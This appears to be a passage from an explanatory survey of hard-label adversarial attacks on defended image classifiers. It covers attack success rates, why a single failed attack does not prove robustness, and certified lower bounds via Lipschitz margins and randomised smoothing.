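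In 2025, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks defended with either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The most effective attack was Prior-OPT with two adversarially trained surrogate models, which it uses to guess the gradient. In the ImageNet tests, both surrogates were ResNet-50 networks, trained with different distortion limits.

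Djilani and colleagues found a similar advantage for other attacks that use surrogates. Adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates against adversarially trained targets by about six percentage points on average, but lowered them by 35 points against an ordinary ResNet-50. They raised the success rate of BASES, which combines several surrogates, from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L. Publishing a robust network therefore gives attackers a better surrogate against other robust networks.

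*GuidedRay* attacks defended models with the same targeted search it uses on undefended ones, and it still needs only the top label. On networks defended by adversarial training or TRADES, it had the highest success rate of the compared attacks at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues list three drawbacks of adversarial training: heavy computation, lower accuracy on ordinary images and the risk of overfitting to the adversarial images used in training. Later improvements have helped less against attacks that only send queries than against those with full access to the model. In the comparison with SignFlip and Square Attack, AutoAttack's success rate fell by about 18 percentage points between ResNet-50 and Swin-L. SignFlip's started at only 4.3% and fell by less than three points.

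### Upper and lower bounds on the distance

A robustness tester wants to know D, the size of the smallest change that makes an image adversarial. If an attack finds an adversarial image at a distance of 2.5, the model is vulnerable at that distance and D is at most 2.5. D may be much smaller, because the search may have stopped in a local minimum, missed an earlier boundary crossing on the same ray or run out of queries. For the same reasons, an attack that finds no adversarial image does not prove that the model is robust.

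The results for ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* show how large this gap can be. SignFlip succeeded on 4.3% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. SignFlip's result alone would therefore overstate the network's robustness, because for at least 39.5% of the images an adversarial example existed within the limit but SignFlip did not find it.

Chen and Gu's tests of RayS on defended networks showed that an attack with full access to a network does not always find the smallest distance to the decision boundary. The best upper bound on that distance for an image is therefore the shortest distance any attack has found. A ranking based on one attack can also mislead. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on the AutoAttack leaderboard, yet several attacks with ordinary surrogates succeeded against it more often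 than against networks with much simpler defences.

To show that a model is safe up to some distance, the tester needs a lower bound on D. Such a bound is called a certified radius. One way to obtain it is to prove that the margin cannot change by more than L per unit of L2 distance. An image with margin m(x0) then keeps its label everywhere within

m(x0) / L

and no ray distance can be shorter than this. In the straight-boundary example, the margin is 10 and the smallest valid L is 5, which certifies the full distance of 2. If the tester can prove only that L is at most 8, the certified radius is 1.25. Together with an attack that stops at 2.5, this shows that D lies between 1.25 and 2.5. At a limit of 2.2, the attack fails and the certificate does not apply, although an adversarial image exists at a distance of 2.

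For real networks, the exact distance to the decision boundary is usually impractical to compute. Djilani and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, under the usual norm limits. Certificates avoid this difficulty by proving a radius smaller than the true distance. If the proof uses a very loose bound on how fast the margin can change, the certified radius may be too small to be useful.

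Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate from noise. The service classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies has that label, and p is above one half, the majority label cannot change within an L2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the distance to a flat boundary that would produce the same share. With σ = 2 and p = 0.84, the radius is about 2, as in the straight-boundary example. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee also holds for boundaries of any other shape.

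The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network without noise. The service has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies or stronger noise. More copies require more computation for every answer and increase the radius only slowly, while stronger noise makes the images harder to classify.
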